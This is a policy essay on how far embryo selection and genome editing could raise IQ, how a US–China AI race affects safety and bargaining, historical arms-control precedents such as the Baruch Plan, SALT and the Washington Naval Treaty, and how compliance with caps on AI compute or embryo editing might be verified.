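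Psychologists scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Suppose a polygenic score has a correlation of r with IQ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. People whose polygenic score is one standard deviation above average will have an average IQ of about 100 + 15 × r.

Embryos from one couple vary less than unrelated people do. The genetic variance among them is half that of the population, so the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. The last ingredient is E(n), which is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is therefore:

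gain in IQ points ≈ E(n) × 15 × r ÷ √2

Researchers usually quote r², the share of the variation in IQ that a score predicts. If r² is 5%, r is 0.224, and choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 3.7 points.

Published estimates differ mainly because they use different values of r. In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that clinics could select on a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, equivalent to an r² of 50% in the formula. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they calculated a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a real score with an r² of 4.3%. They paired the genomes of young Greek men at random and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. The gain was about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five, the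 typical number in an IVF cycle.

Scores have improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates that the best public score predicts 4.9% of the variation within families, and that no score of the usual kind could exceed 14%, however much data went into it. A company that sells its own score reports that, in 4,642 pairs of British siblings, the score predicted about 13% of the variation in a reasoning test lasting a few minutes. After correcting for the noise in such a short test and adding an American sample, the company's researchers arrived at about 20%.

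| Assumption | r² | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public score | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Sceptic's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Company's score, corrected for noise | 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The correction is reasonable, because genes affect a child's ability, not the child's luck on one short test. The same noise probably makes the sceptic's ceiling too low. But the company keeps its method secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the score. The company also found that the score lost little of its predictive power within families, whereas Lin, Procopio and colleagues found in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* that about half the predictive power of such scores came from differences between families. Those differences do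 not help a couple choose among their own embryos.

The company's score would also work less well in China. It relies on data from people of European descent, and in a sample of 136 East Asian Americans it was only about 59% as strong, which would reduce the gain from ten embryos to a little over 4 points. The sample is small, but a Chinese clinic would probably want a score built from Chinese data.

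Companies' advertising can make the gain from embryo selection look larger. In November 2026 Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the best embryo and the worst, the gain over an average embryo is about half that, or 7 points. According to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026), professional organisations have called such services premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

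The formula also assumes that the best embryo becomes a child. In practice some embryos are lost in storage, fail to implant or miscarry, and the clinic has to use the next best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, included these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. A theoretical gain of about 3 points fell to between 0.4 and 0.7. Better scores would raise those figures but would not prevent the losses.

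For any one child, other influences easily outweigh the gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with average parents, ten embryos and a genetic score with an r² of 15%. The selected child's IQ would probably fall between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. Much of the narrower range came from assuming that the score and the parents' IQs together captured all the genetic influence. Even then, the child had about a one in four chance of being below average.

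### Hundreds of embryos

Each additional embryo helps less than the one before. With the company's score, the formula gives 7 points from ten embryos, 12 from a hundred and 15 from a thousand. IVF cannot supply enough eggs for the larger gains, which depend on making eggs from ordinary cells by in vitro gametogenesis. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls the technique a priority for that reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

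The same technique could allow iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into new eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* suggests the process could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, but identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main obstacle.

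Iterated selection would suit a state programme better than it would suit most parents. The first optimised embryos would be very expensive, but a government could spread the cost over many children. However, the children would be less closely related to the couples raising them, and many couples would presumably object. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that the method was more than ten years away and might take decades.

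### Editing many sites at once

Because editing can add variants that neither parent carries, its effects could in theory be far larger than those of selection. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of changing up to ten sites linked to a common disease. In its model, the lifetime risk among people with edited genomes fell from 10% to 0.2% for type 2 diabetes and from 5% to under 0.6% for Alzheimer's disease, but only from 15% to 9% for depression. The gains were greatest for diseases with rare protective variants, because almost everyone lacks those variants and could benefit from the edit.

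These calculations concern disease. Intelligence is a harder target because thousands of variants influence it, and a typical variant linked to a complex trait shifts that trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points on the IQ scale. At that size, a gain of 15 points would require at least a hundred successful changes. In the 2026 experiments at Columbia, researchers changed two targets in the same embryo.

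No one knows which hundred changes to make, either. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a harmless variant often travels with a neighbour that affects the trait. A polygenic score can use either one, because both predict the outcome, but editing helps only if it changes the variant that causes the effect. Visscher and colleagues assumed in their figures that the right variants had been found. When they assumed instead that the two most important of ten heart-disease variants were the wrong ones, the predicted reduction in risk fell from 32-fold to about 10-fold.

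A correct edit can also do harm, because many variants affect several traits, and some protect against one disease while raising the risk of another. Unintended edits elsewhere in the genome are another risk, which grows with the number of changes. A large shift in a single trait might make an embryo unviable. Embryo selection avoids some of these dangers because it doesn't alter the embryo's DNA.

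Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of disease-causing variants may become technically possible in about 30 years. They note that engineered CRISPR proteins have already made dozens of edits at once, though not in embryos meant for pregnancy. Anomaly likewise expects that editing many sites "may be quite a few years away". Neither forecast includes the years of follow-up that a cautious regulator would want before allowing wide use.

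### Births and the wait for adulthood

A child born in 2030 will start work around 2050 and will probably not run a laboratory or a ministry until the 2060s or later. If a country used embryo selection for every child born from 2030 onwards, and each child gained the full 7.3 IQ points, those children would make up about a quarter of the workforce by 2060. The average IQ of the workforce would have risen by less than 2 points.

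Today's methods of embryo selection require IVF, so no country could use them for every child. *Techno-natalism* (Willy and Faria, 2025) reports that IVF accounts for between 1% and 3% of births in most Western countries, about 6% in Israel and 7% in Denmark. In 2018 China carried out 759 treatment cycles per million people, compared with 922 in the United States and 5,711 in Israel. If 3% of the babies born in a country in one year gained 7.3 points, the average for all babies born that year would rise by about 0.2 points.

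An ambitious government might care more about the number of exceptional scientists than about average IQ. On a standard bell curve, about 135 in every 100,000 people have an IQ above 145. A gain of 7.3 points would raise that to about 600. In a country with eight million births a year, close to China's recent level, selecting 100,000 embryos a year would add about 460 such children to the 10,800 born anyway, an increase of 4%. Doubling the number would take about 2.3 million selected births a year, which is nearly 30% of all births and four times the share of births that result from IVF in Denmark.

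These calculations use the most favourable current score and ignore losses during IVF, so the true effect would be smaller. A higher IQ also translates only weakly into income. In the company's own data on siblings, choosing the best of ten embryos would correspond to a rise in family income of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Willy and Faria call the national effect of reproductive technology negligible in most countries today. They still expect countries that adopt it to gain an advantage if it proves safe and effective, partly because it would allow more births and reduce inherited disease. China, which has about one child per woman, may find those benefits more attractive than a gain of a few IQ points. In October 2024 its central government called for wider insurance coverage of fertility treatment to help raise the birth rate. Wider use of IVF would also make embryo selection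 easier to expand later.

Some people who worry about AI have hoped that genetic enhancement could make AI safer by producing much more capable researchers to work on the problem. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced Shulman and Bostrom's study, described iterated selection as strategically relevant to developing safe AI. But the first of these researchers would need some 25 years to grow up and train, so the plan could work only if AI progress took decades or governments held it back for that long, as MIRI's later draft treaty might do.

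### What AI could speed up

AI could shorten some of the wait by improving polygenic scores. The company with the secret score has already used a neural network to fill in missing test results before looking for relevant variants. But the score's accuracy also came from pooling many genetic studies, and better algorithms cannot predict the effects of upbringing or chance. Larger samples of people who have taken longer, more reliable tests may help as much as better models.

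AI may make more difference to editing, because distinguishing the variants that cause a trait from those near them requires finding patterns in large amounts of data. Visscher and colleagues expect new computational methods and larger studies to identify many disease-causing variants within a few decades. Evo 2 and the AI-designed CRISPR proteins that Drexel describes are early signs that AI can help with parts of the work. Choosing a hundred changes that would safely raise a child's intelligence is much harder, because the effects are smaller and no one can test the result quickly.

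Even very rapid progress in genome editing would take decades to affect the workforce. If AI cut Visscher and colleagues' 30 years to five, the first children with edits at many sites would be born in the early 2030s and start work in the early 2050s. AI would have had more than two decades to develop by then, and if it were doing most intellectual work, a few extra IQ points among human workers might matter little. However, Willy and Faria note that a country needs highly skilled people to develop AI in the first place. That gives a government a reason to train and recruit researchers now, but children born from selected embryos would grow up too late to help.

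### How rivalry affects safety in AI

AI advances much faster than genome editing. China's three-month lag in public models is about a third as long as a pregnancy. A company can deploy a new AI model the day testing ends and run as many copies as its chips allow.

The advantage AI could give is far less certain than the advantage from genetics. There is no formula like the one for embryos, and serious estimates range from benefits like those of electricity to permanent dominance. A government that believes the higher estimates has a strong reason to hurry, and hurrying can make the technology more dangerous.

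*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

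A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and so has much more reason to cut corners on safety. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others are doing.

The outcome depends partly on how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, because teams gain little by dropping precautions if better engineering decides the race. It also depends on what the teams know. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams when the largest possible difference in ability matters as much to winning as the difference between taking every precaution and taking none.

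| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Their own ability only | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's position, including its own. Each team then has to weigh that risk against an average chance of winning. When all the positions are known, the leader can work out the highest safety level it can choose without making it worthwhile for the second team to try to overtake. That level is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

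At the lower level of enmity, though, the race is safer when every team knows all the teams' abilities than when each knows only its own. A team that knows only that it is weak may gamble, while a leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80% even when no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

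For the United States and China, the model partly supports both sides of the argument. A larger American lead would let the leader take more care, as supporters of staying ahead argue. Less hostility would have the same effect without a larger lead. If American companies overestimated how close China was, they might cut precautions as if the race were that close.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single finish line, one winner, the same level of enmity among all teams and randomly assigned abilities. Real companies release one model after another, and their products compete even when they are not the best. Some laboratories may fear a disaster more than a rival's victory, and others may not believe in the danger at all.

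Critics of the model have also questioned its assumption that safety always slows a team down. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell and use, so some safety work improves performance. One reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator could punish a company for neglecting safety, but no regulator has authority over both American and Chinese laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues proposed building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They expected agreements to be most useful when winning depends more on risk-taking than on ability, which is also when each team has the most to gain by breaking one.

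## Is it harder to negotiate once a rival has advanced?

Even after one country has moved ahead, some terms may still suit both, because each could gain by avoiding the burdens of a race. But a lead changes the terms that the leading country will accept, and supporters of early limits expect bargaining to get harder at that point.

### Worse terms, or no deal

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100 points, and each loses 20 points by racing, whoever wins. The leader wins with probability q, so it can expect 100q − 20 points from racing, while the laggard can expect 100(1 − q) − 20. An equal cap would stop the race and give each country half the prize, or 50 points.

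The leader will accept the equal cap only if 100q − 20 ≤ 50, so its chance of winning, q, must be at most 0.7. A country with a 60% chance would still prefer the cap, because the 20 points lost by racing would reduce its expected result to 40. A country with a 90% chance expects 70 points from racing and would refuse the 50 offered by the cap.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected points from racing | Laggard's expected points from racing | Leader's share in a deal both would accept |
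|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 70% | 50 | 10 | 50 to 90 |
| 90% | 70 | −10 | 70 to 100 |

When the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the equal cap is out of reach, but other deals are still possible. If the countries split the prize 70 to 30, the leader does as well as it would by racing, and the laggard does 40 points better. At 80 to 20, both gain. The laggard would accept almost any split, since it expects to lose 10 points by racing. The leader may therefore hold out for more than 70, because the laggard's threat to go on racing at those odds is hard to believe.

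The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because fighting is costly for both sides, there should be some settlement that both would prefer to it. When one side grows stronger, the acceptable settlements shift in its favour but don't disappear. A lead can therefore explain why the weaker side gets worse terms, but not why the two sides fail to agree.

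The expected harm from racing matters as much as the lead. If the leading country came to think the race might end in catastrophe, and so put the expected harm at 40 points instead of 20, it would accept an equal cap even with a 90% chance of winning. MIRI relies on a similar change of mind when it argues that fear of extinction could lead both governments to sign.

### Why governments miss deals that would suit both

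A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it. Suppose the two countries in the example are level this year and agree to an equal cap. One of them keeps building chip factories, which the cap allows, and by next year it would have a 90% chance of winning if the race restarted. Racing would then be worth 70 points to it, against 50 under the cap. It can promise now not to use that advantage, but no court or police force could enforce the promise. So the other country may decide to race at once, while its chances are still even.

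Fearon worked out when a state in this position would go to war. In his model, two states divide something worth 1 point in each period. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ in every later period. The declining state would pay a cost c to fight, and both states give the next period a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. The declining state does better by attacking now if:

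δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

A large expected shift in power makes the left side bigger. The right side shrinks as the states care more about the future, so patience makes war more likely here. The declining state may attack because it dreads the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay cautious in the Balkans once it was stronger.

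Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, emphasises shifts in power that are both large and fast. When power shifts slowly, two governments can adjust the terms every few years, and neither has much reason to strike first. This makes negotiation over human genetics easier, because edited children would take decades to change a country's strength. In AI, some people expect a decisive shift within months. The blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack.

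Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation does not specify how fighting would solve the commitment problem. The objection also applies to racing, because unless one side wins outright, another year of competition may leave both governments just as distrustful and with more powerful technology.

Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Similarly, if the United States gave China advanced chips in return for restraint, China would be stronger at the next negotiation.

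Some prizes are also hard to divide. Permanent military dominance, for example, is harder to split 70 to 30 than a market or the world's supply of chips. Fearon doubted that this often prevents a deal, because governments can add other concessions or even draw lots. In the example, a draw that gave the leader a 90% chance would offer both countries the same odds as the race and save each of them 20 points. But the loser would then have to let its rival take the prize, and would have a strong incentive to cheat. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another form of commitment problem.

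The two sides may also disagree about who is ahead. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 60 of the 100 points. No split can satisfy both if their estimates add up to more than 140%. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had simply claimed to be strong, and revealing their war plan as proof would have ruined it.

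A government could prove its lead in AI by letting a rival's experts examine its best unreleased model, but the experts might learn how to build a similar one. The government might also prefer to hide its lead, because revealing it could provoke sabotage.

### Advances that are hard to undo

A government that regrets a race may be unable to reverse the advances it produced, because knowledge spreads and is hard to destroy. A company can delete a model, but its researchers still know how they trained it, and some of them will move to other companies or countries.

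Industries and armed services also defend what they have, and their leaders often advise the government on whether a limit would be safe.

In genetics, a rival's advance could include the birth of children with edited genomes, which no treaty could undo. A decent agreement would have to protect those children, so it could stop further births but could not restore the earlier balance. This is a good reason to settle the rules before many such children exist, but a weaker reason to expect a bargaining crisis, because a few hundred edited people would add almost nothing to a country's power.

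Governments can limit an advance without reversing it by agreeing to stop where they are. But a freeze tends to suit the country that is ahead, which was one of the difficulties in the first nuclear negotiations.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the terms to a United Nations commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, license and inspect the rest, and take control of the world's uranium. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect violators. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew about producing atomic energy.

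Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Governments would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and only then consider how to enforce the ban. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

The American and Soviet proposals each asked the other side to go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building. American officials thought they needed the bomb to balance the Soviet army in Europe as they brought their own soldiers home. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet diplomats argued that no negotiation could be fair while Washington could use its nuclear monopoly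 to coerce other countries.

Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of nuclear policy from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for control can attract broad support, and the vote is consistent with that. But the vote made no practical difference, because Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

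Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that his approval does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. He wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's.

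The blog post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* treats the first Soviet test, in 1949, as the event that ended the chance for international control. The Department of Energy considers the plan dead by early 1947. The earlier date fits the Soviet documents better, so Soviet success with the bomb cannot have caused the plan to fail. The United States was ahead and had made an offer, though it would give up its own bombs last. The Soviet Union expected to catch up and saw little reason to accept limits while it was at its weakest.

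### Missiles with several warheads

The United States was ahead again in 1969, this time in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads carried on a single missile but each aimed at a different target. It had begun flight tests in August 1968, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes a plan by Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, to freeze the number of land-based missile launchers and ban both missile defences and MIRVs, which are missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. The MIRV ban had to come before either side had tested the weapon enough to deploy it, because satellites and radar could detect flight tests but could not count the warheads inside a finished missile. Once testing had reached that point, a ban would have needed inspectors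 at missile sites, which Moscow would not allow.

President Richard Nixon forbade Smith to offer the freeze. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep a technological advantage. Congress was pressing for a ban on MIRVs, so the two men designed one that the Soviet Union was sure to reject because it required inspections on Soviet territory. Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were "very smart indeed to suggest banning something you don't have" when the Americans already had it.

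The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972. For five years it allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, but it didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Kissinger's deputy estimated that the United States would have about 5,900 warheads on its land and submarine missiles, and the Soviet Union 3,700.

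That advantage was brief, because the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In November 1974 the two governments provisionally agreed that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. Kissinger told reporters shortly afterwards that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

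This is good evidence that a country will refuse a limit because it is ahead, and that waiting can leave both sides with a much looser one. But the American lead in MIRVs was not the only reason. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon argues that Nixon and Kissinger understood the consequences and accepted them. The United States was falling behind in missile numbers as the Soviet Union produced 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and they saw extra warheads as the cheapest answer.

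Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs "a truly fateful decision". But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and tight limits on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. Kissinger later suggested letting the Soviets have more launchers in total in exchange for the Americans having more missiles with MIRVs. According to a Department of Defense history, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, dismissed the idea because he saw little value in a lead in MIRVs if American missiles lacked accuracy and lifting power.

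### Rough parity and China's refusal

SALT is also evidence against the claim that a rival's progress makes agreement harder, because the Soviet advance helped to make the agreement possible. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles in 1964, when the United States was far ahead, but the proposal produced no agreement. Formal talks began in November 1969, as the Soviet arsenal was approaching the American one. By then each country could destroy the other, and Kissinger told senators that this shared danger had given the two countries something of a common outlook. In the terms of the example, the leader's chance of winning had fallen so far that a roughly equal cap became worth accepting.

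China has viewed nuclear limits much as a laggard would in the example. It signed the 1996 nuclear test ban but has refused to negotiate limits on the size of its arsenal alongside the United States and Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, said China would gladly join such talks the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's. In August 2025 the foreign ministry called the idea of three-way talks "neither reasonable nor realistic". China again declined to take part in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired.

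China's reluctance to negotiate is largely due to the gap between the two arsenals. Recent American estimates put China's at about 600 warheads, while the United States has about 3,700. A freeze would hold China at roughly a sixth of the American total, and an equal cap at China's level would require the United States to give up more than 3,000 warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 by 2030. If SALT is a guide, Beijing may become more willing to negotiate as the gap narrows, though it may also ask for more.

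### The Washington Naval Treaty

Unequal limits can last for years. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their largest warships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure but accepted 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew it would settle for less than 70%.

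In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan that they would not build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left the smaller Japanese fleet in a strong position near home. The United States also agreed to scrap battleships it was still building, although it had the money and shipyards to outbuild everyone else. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because its rivals then have less reason to attack.

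The treaty's limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Battleships suited this kind of bargain because governments could divide tonnage in any proportion, and a country that cheated would have needed years to build a ship that was very hard to hide. However, the treaty had a gap similar to SALT's. It limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and the navies began competing in cruisers instead. Many Japanese officers also resented Japan's smaller share and pressed their government to end the treaty.

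### What Beijing might want for an AI cap

The United States is ahead in AI, and a freeze would lock in its lead in models and compute. Stalin's refusal in 1946 and China's position on nuclear weapons suggest that Beijing would reject a plain freeze.

China's willingness to negotiate depends largely on how its leaders expect the gap with the United States to change. If they expect to catch up within a few years, they have good reason to wait. If they expect American AI to start improving itself and pull away, a freeze at today's gap would look attractive, but American leaders who expected the same thing would want to keep going. Both governments are likely to want a halt at the same time only if each fears that the other is about to gain ground, or if both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

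The Chinese experts who wrote about AI talks in 2026 did not say what China would want in return for accepting a cap. Its first demand would probably be access to chips. The United States could relax its export controls in stages as China kept to the cap, but every shipment would make China better able to race if the deal collapsed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests developing chips that can run models but not train them. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a country that can run more copies of a capable model can also do more research with them.

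International inspectors could also supervise advanced chips in Chinese data centres. When Baruch proposed spreading the authority's atomic plants around the world, he considered the risk that a country would seize one. He thought it might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months with a seized plant. A government that expelled the inspectors from a finished data centre could start training AI models almost immediately, unless the chips prevented it.

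Beijing might instead ask the United States to give up some of its own advantage. Washington could shut down part of its computing capacity, as it scrapped battleships in 1922, or let China build up to a common ceiling while American companies stopped expanding theirs. Either would be easier than a freeze for China to defend at home, but an American president who thinks the lead is worth keeping would be much less likely to accept it. Washington would give up less by granting China a formal veto over later changes to the rules, which Scher and colleagues already include in their draft treaty.

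The United States could also offer concessions outside AI. Fearon points out that governments can often rescue a deal by linking it to other issues, and Beijing has made such links before. In July 2024 it suspended talks with Washington on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Unlike chips, concessions on tariffs or Taiwan would not increase China's computing power, but they would give new groups in Washington a reason to oppose the deal.

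China would also need some assurance that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. In 1968, before taking office, Nixon told Soviet leaders that he would not be bound by any agreement Johnson might reach with them. A future president could restore chip controls in weeks, while Chinese companies that had stopped training models would have lost months or years of work. American officials, in turn, worry that China would keep the chips and resume training.

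Small exchanges might help with both fears. The United States could release a limited number of chips for every few months of restraint, so that neither side would gain much by cheating at any one step. Baruch's plan also proceeded in stages, but it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. A Chinese negotiator would probably insist on receiving some chips at the start.

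## Can compliance be checked?

A staged trade of chips for restraint would work only if each government could tell, before the next shipment, whether the other had kept its side of the deal. Satellites and spies can provide some of that information, but the rest depends on access that the inspected country controls.

### Openness and exposure

Fearon's argument about war also applies to arming, so agreed limits on arms should be common, but they are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a country can remove the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for this rarity, by allowing inspections. But inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating without putting the inspected country in danger, and sometimes no level of access does both.

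Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though, they argue, it had nothing to hide. Its leaders believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow them. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could count without visiting the other.

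Their model also shows how good the checking has to be. If the two sides value the future almost as much as the present, a deal without inspectors can hold when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from cheating successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

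Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 20 points and k is 1 point. If successful cheating is worth 60 points, the chance of detection must be at least 17%. This minimum rises to 50% if successful cheating is worth 120 points, and to 94% if it is worth 200. So if governments think AI could bring permanent dominance, they will need near-certain detection. A modest chance might be enough for genome editing, which would add little to a country's power for decades. The required chance of detection is lower if governments fear the race itself more. If avoiding the race were worth 40 points instead of 20, and successful cheating were worth 120, the minimum would fall from 50% to 19%.

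### Where the two technologies fall

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. It helps if outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It also helps if the technology has few uses, because inspecting something that the whole army and economy rely on reveals far more than the treaty covers.

Missiles became easier to check once they were launched from different sites than space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors at both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still flew from open pads, so American negotiators could drop the demand. Nuclear plants are harder to check, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the nuclear industry is largely separate from the rest of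 the economy, and governments have let inspectors in. By the late 1970s, military satellites were neither easy to tell from civilian ones nor largely separate from the wider economy. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and in the first, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon.

AI does badly on both scales. The same model can write a company's software or look for flaws in an enemy's network, and an inspector might have to read its code and its users' requests to tell which it was doing. Because armies, banks, hospitals and laboratories all use AI, the inspector would also see many of their secrets. A treaty against military AI alone would therefore be extremely hard to check. With a cap on computing, inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian uses, because the cap would apply to every large training run. But they would still need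 access to data centres full of sensitive work.

Compliance on human genome editing depends mainly on whether clinics transfer edited embryos to women's wombs, which looks like ordinary IVF from outside. Hospitals, farms and drug companies all use editing tools, but heritable human editing would take place in fertility clinics, which hold few military secrets. In this respect it resembles nuclear power more than AI, because the forbidden activity is hard to distinguish from permitted work but a government could admit inspectors without much risk to its security. Inspections would intrude more on patients, because the inspectors would need their medical records.

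### Finding the chips

An AI inspectorate would begin with chips, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. Inspectors at these companies' plants could register each new chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. China's own chipmakers would also have to admit inspectors.

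Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million untraced. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch has identified which buildings house the chips in only 15% of cases, although it looked only for large sites.

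Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they do not rule out that a government deliberately hiding a site could keep one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips undetected.

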